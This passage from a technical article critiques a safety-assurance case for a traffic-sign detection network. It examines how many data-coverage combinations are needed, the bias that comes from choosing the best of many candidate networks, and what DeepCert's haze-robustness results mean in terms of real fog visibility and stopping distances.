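|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Hidden part of the sign | None, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers gives

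$$4 \cdot 4 \cdot 4 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 = 1{,}728$$

combinations, which happens to equal the number of physical signs in GTSRB. DR5 belongs to a requirement for all classes, and across 43 classes there are 74,304 cells to fill. Even if the developers could spread their 52,000 images perfectly, almost a third of the cells would stay empty.

DR5 requires only "each viable combination", so the number of combinations depends on what "viable" means, which Hawkins doesn't define. It could mean physically possible. Suppose the developers decide that glare doesn't occur in medium or high rain or fog. That leaves 756 combinations and about 32,500 cells, with an average of 1.6 images per cell. One or two images are too few to show that the detector works in a cell.

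"Viable" could also be read as "affordable", but developers could then declare a combination unviable because they have no images of it, and DR5 would always hold. They need to finalise the list of viable combinations, with a reason for each exclusion, before they count their images.

Pairwise testing would reduce the work most, since about 20 well-chosen combinations would cover every pair of values. But they might leave out Hawkins's example of a difficult image, a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, because it combines three values. Covering every group of three values takes at least 64 combinations.

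Shahbeigi and colleagues offer another way to limit the number of combinations. Engineers and domain experts leave out any condition that doesn't affect the network, and record the exclusion in the ODD so that others can check it. For instance, if tests showed that minor damage makes no difference, the developers could merge it with "none", which would reduce the total from 1,728 to 1,152.

A workable version of DR5 might require all groups of three values for every class, and every physically possible combination for stop signs and other signs where an error could have severe consequences. It would also need a minimum number of different physical signs per cell. Otherwise the developers could fill every cell by adding synthetic weather, glare and damage to each of 40 stop signs in all 1,728 ways, which would produce 69,120 images of only 40 signs.

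Hawkins describes a weaker check than any of these versions. The developers count the images for each condition and find too few with heavy rain. They add synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. A count by condition can make the dataset look complete even if no image combines heavy rain with darkness.

MLR2 has a similar gap, because it doesn't specify whether the mAP of 0.90 applies to every combination or to all images together. A pooled score could hide a complete failure in dense fog. But reaching 0.90 for a half-hidden, badly damaged sign in dense fog at night may be impossible with any camera. If so, the developers would have to report this limit to the vehicle team, as ISO/PAS 8800 requires when a component meets its requirements for only part of its inputs.

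### One network from many

The developers use a YOLO detector. They start from an automated truck's perception network and continue training it on the new data, which takes less computing than training from scratch. They also use mix-up, which blends pairs of training images, and log each decision and the reason for it.

The developers train many candidates and keep those that meet MLR1 and MLR2 on the internal test data. From these they select one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other candidate makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other. Several candidates usually qualify, so the developers must still weigh missed signs against false detections. A plot of mAP alone doesn't show this trade-off, because mAP merges the two kinds of error. The AMLAS article more sensibly compares the candidates by SR1 and SR2.

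Choosing the best of many candidates also makes the result look better than it is. Suppose 50 candidates all have a true mAP of 0.89 and the test measures each with a random error of about 0.01. The best one will typically score about 0.91 and appear to meet MLR1.

To address this, people in the use case who took no part in development create a separate verification dataset, and the selected network has to pass again on it. They deliberately include many difficult cases, such as extreme values of the listed conditions, so the dataset doesn't need the balance that DR4 requires of the training data. If real images aren't available, they alter existing ones.

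### How DeepCert measures robustness

Fog is particularly difficult for the car's camera, so the testers want to know how much fog the network can tolerate. Hawkins uses DeepCert for this. Paterson, Wu and colleagues introduced the method in *DeepCert* (2021) because proofs about tiny changes to arbitrary pixels don't cover natural effects such as haze, blur or altered contrast, which change many pixels a lot.

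DeepCert adds haze by mixing each pixel $x$ with a haze colour $C$:

$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\, C$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the image is unchanged, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ only the haze colour remains. At 0.5, the contrast between any two pixels is halved.

For each image, DeepCert searches for the haze level at which the network starts to fail, beginning at 0.5. If the network classifies the image correctly at that level, DeepCert tests 0.75 next. Otherwise, it tests 0.25. It keeps halving the interval until it is narrower than 0.002, which takes nine steps. Repeating this for all images gives a curve of accuracy against haze, which developers can use to compare networks.

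The most accurate network in clear conditions isn't always the best in haze. In the DeepCert study, Paterson and colleagues trained six networks to classify German speed-limit signs. Model 3A was the most accurate on clear images, with 98.8% against 98.4% for model 3B, but 3B was more accurate at haze levels above about 0.7. Both networks assigned an image of nothing but haze to one class of sign, which is the only reason that class seemed almost immune to haze.

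Halving the interval is fast but can overlook failures. In the study, a network misclassified one CIFAR-10 image at a haze level of 0.07, classified it correctly at 0.18 and misclassified it again at 0.365. The test reported only 0.365, because the search doesn't return to lower levels once the network has passed at 0.25.

DeepCert can rule out such gaps with Marabou, a formal verification tool. Marabou searches for any haze level between 0 and a limit at which another class scores at least as high as the correct one. If it proves that none exists, the network classifies that image correctly at every level up to the limit. Paterson and colleagues found the failure at 0.07 this way. They checked 30 sign images on each of two networks, and the proofs and the tests agreed.

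The proofs also showed why haze needs its own analysis. For one sign, two networks tolerated equally small changes to arbitrary pixels, but one withstood haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. Both networks were small and about 82% to 85% accurate, and the images measured 32 by 32 pixels.

### What a haze level of 0.5 means

Hawkins reports that the selected network, "Model 3b", meets the required mAP of 0.90 at haze levels up to 0.5. This is the main verification result in the use case, but it is weaker than it looks.

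It may not be a measurement of a real detector, because the AMLAS article has a plot with the same limit of 0.5 and describes it as an illustrative example. The name "Model 3b" recalls model 3B from the DeepCert study, but that network classifies cropped speed-limit signs and is measured by accuracy rather than mAP. Hawkins doesn't explain how the developers adapted DeepCert to a detector. They could calculate the mAP of a whole test set at each haze level, but this would be a test, not a proof. The AMLAS article refers to a different verification method for the accuracy of the bounding boxes.

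Even if the result is real, it doesn't show that the network meets MLR2. The requirement lists fog as "none", "low", "medium" and "high", and Hawkins doesn't convert these words into haze levels. A standard model of fog makes this possible. If $d$ is the distance to the sign and $V$ the visibility, meaning the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, then

$$\varepsilon \approx 1 - e^{-3d/V}$$

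For a sign 80 metres away, a haze level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog. If visibility is 100 metres, the haze level at 80 metres is 0.91, and it falls to 0.5 only when the car is 23 metres from the sign. With a 1.5-second delay and firm braking, a car can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 35 km/h or less. The network could therefore pass the haze test and still detect the sign too late.

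The testers also want to show that the detector recognises stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the use case includes no data on human performance. Stallkamp and colleagues had 32 people classify GTSRB's test images, and a similar experiment with foggy images would provide it.

The synthetic fog in the training data comes from simple mathematical models, and DeepCert also generates its haze with such a model. If the two models are the same, the test shows little about how the network performs in real fog, so the verification data should include photographs taken in fog, or at least synthetic fog from a different model.

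To repair this link, the developers would define each fog level by its visibility in metres and test the detector at the distances and speeds assumed in SR1. They would also need results for rain, glare, darkness, hidden signs and damage, since Hawkins reports a robustness result only for haze. If the network doesn't perform well enough in dense fog, Hawkins suggests renegotiating the requirements so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then need a reliable way to measure the fog.

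### What the use case leaves out

Hawkins states several limits of the use case. It covers only errors from functional insufficiencies, and Hawkins assumes that engineers deal with random hardware failures and systematic faults in the computing platform elsewhere, under ISO 26262. The use case doesn't address every requirement in ISO/PAS 8800, and its list of six conditions is simplified. It goes through the lifecycle only once, whereas a real project would return to earlier stages after each finding.

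The example stops after verifying the component. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to test the integrated AI system and validate that it meets its safety requirements in the vehicle. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the next phase, in which developers monitor the system in operation and need a new approval for every modified version before it returns to the road.

In the AMLAS article's example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library than the one used for training, and the conversion stores the network's weights with less precision. A network that only just reached a mAP of 0.90 during development could fall below it in the car. The developers therefore repeat the verification on the car's own hardware to show that the converted network still meets SR1, SR2 and SR3.
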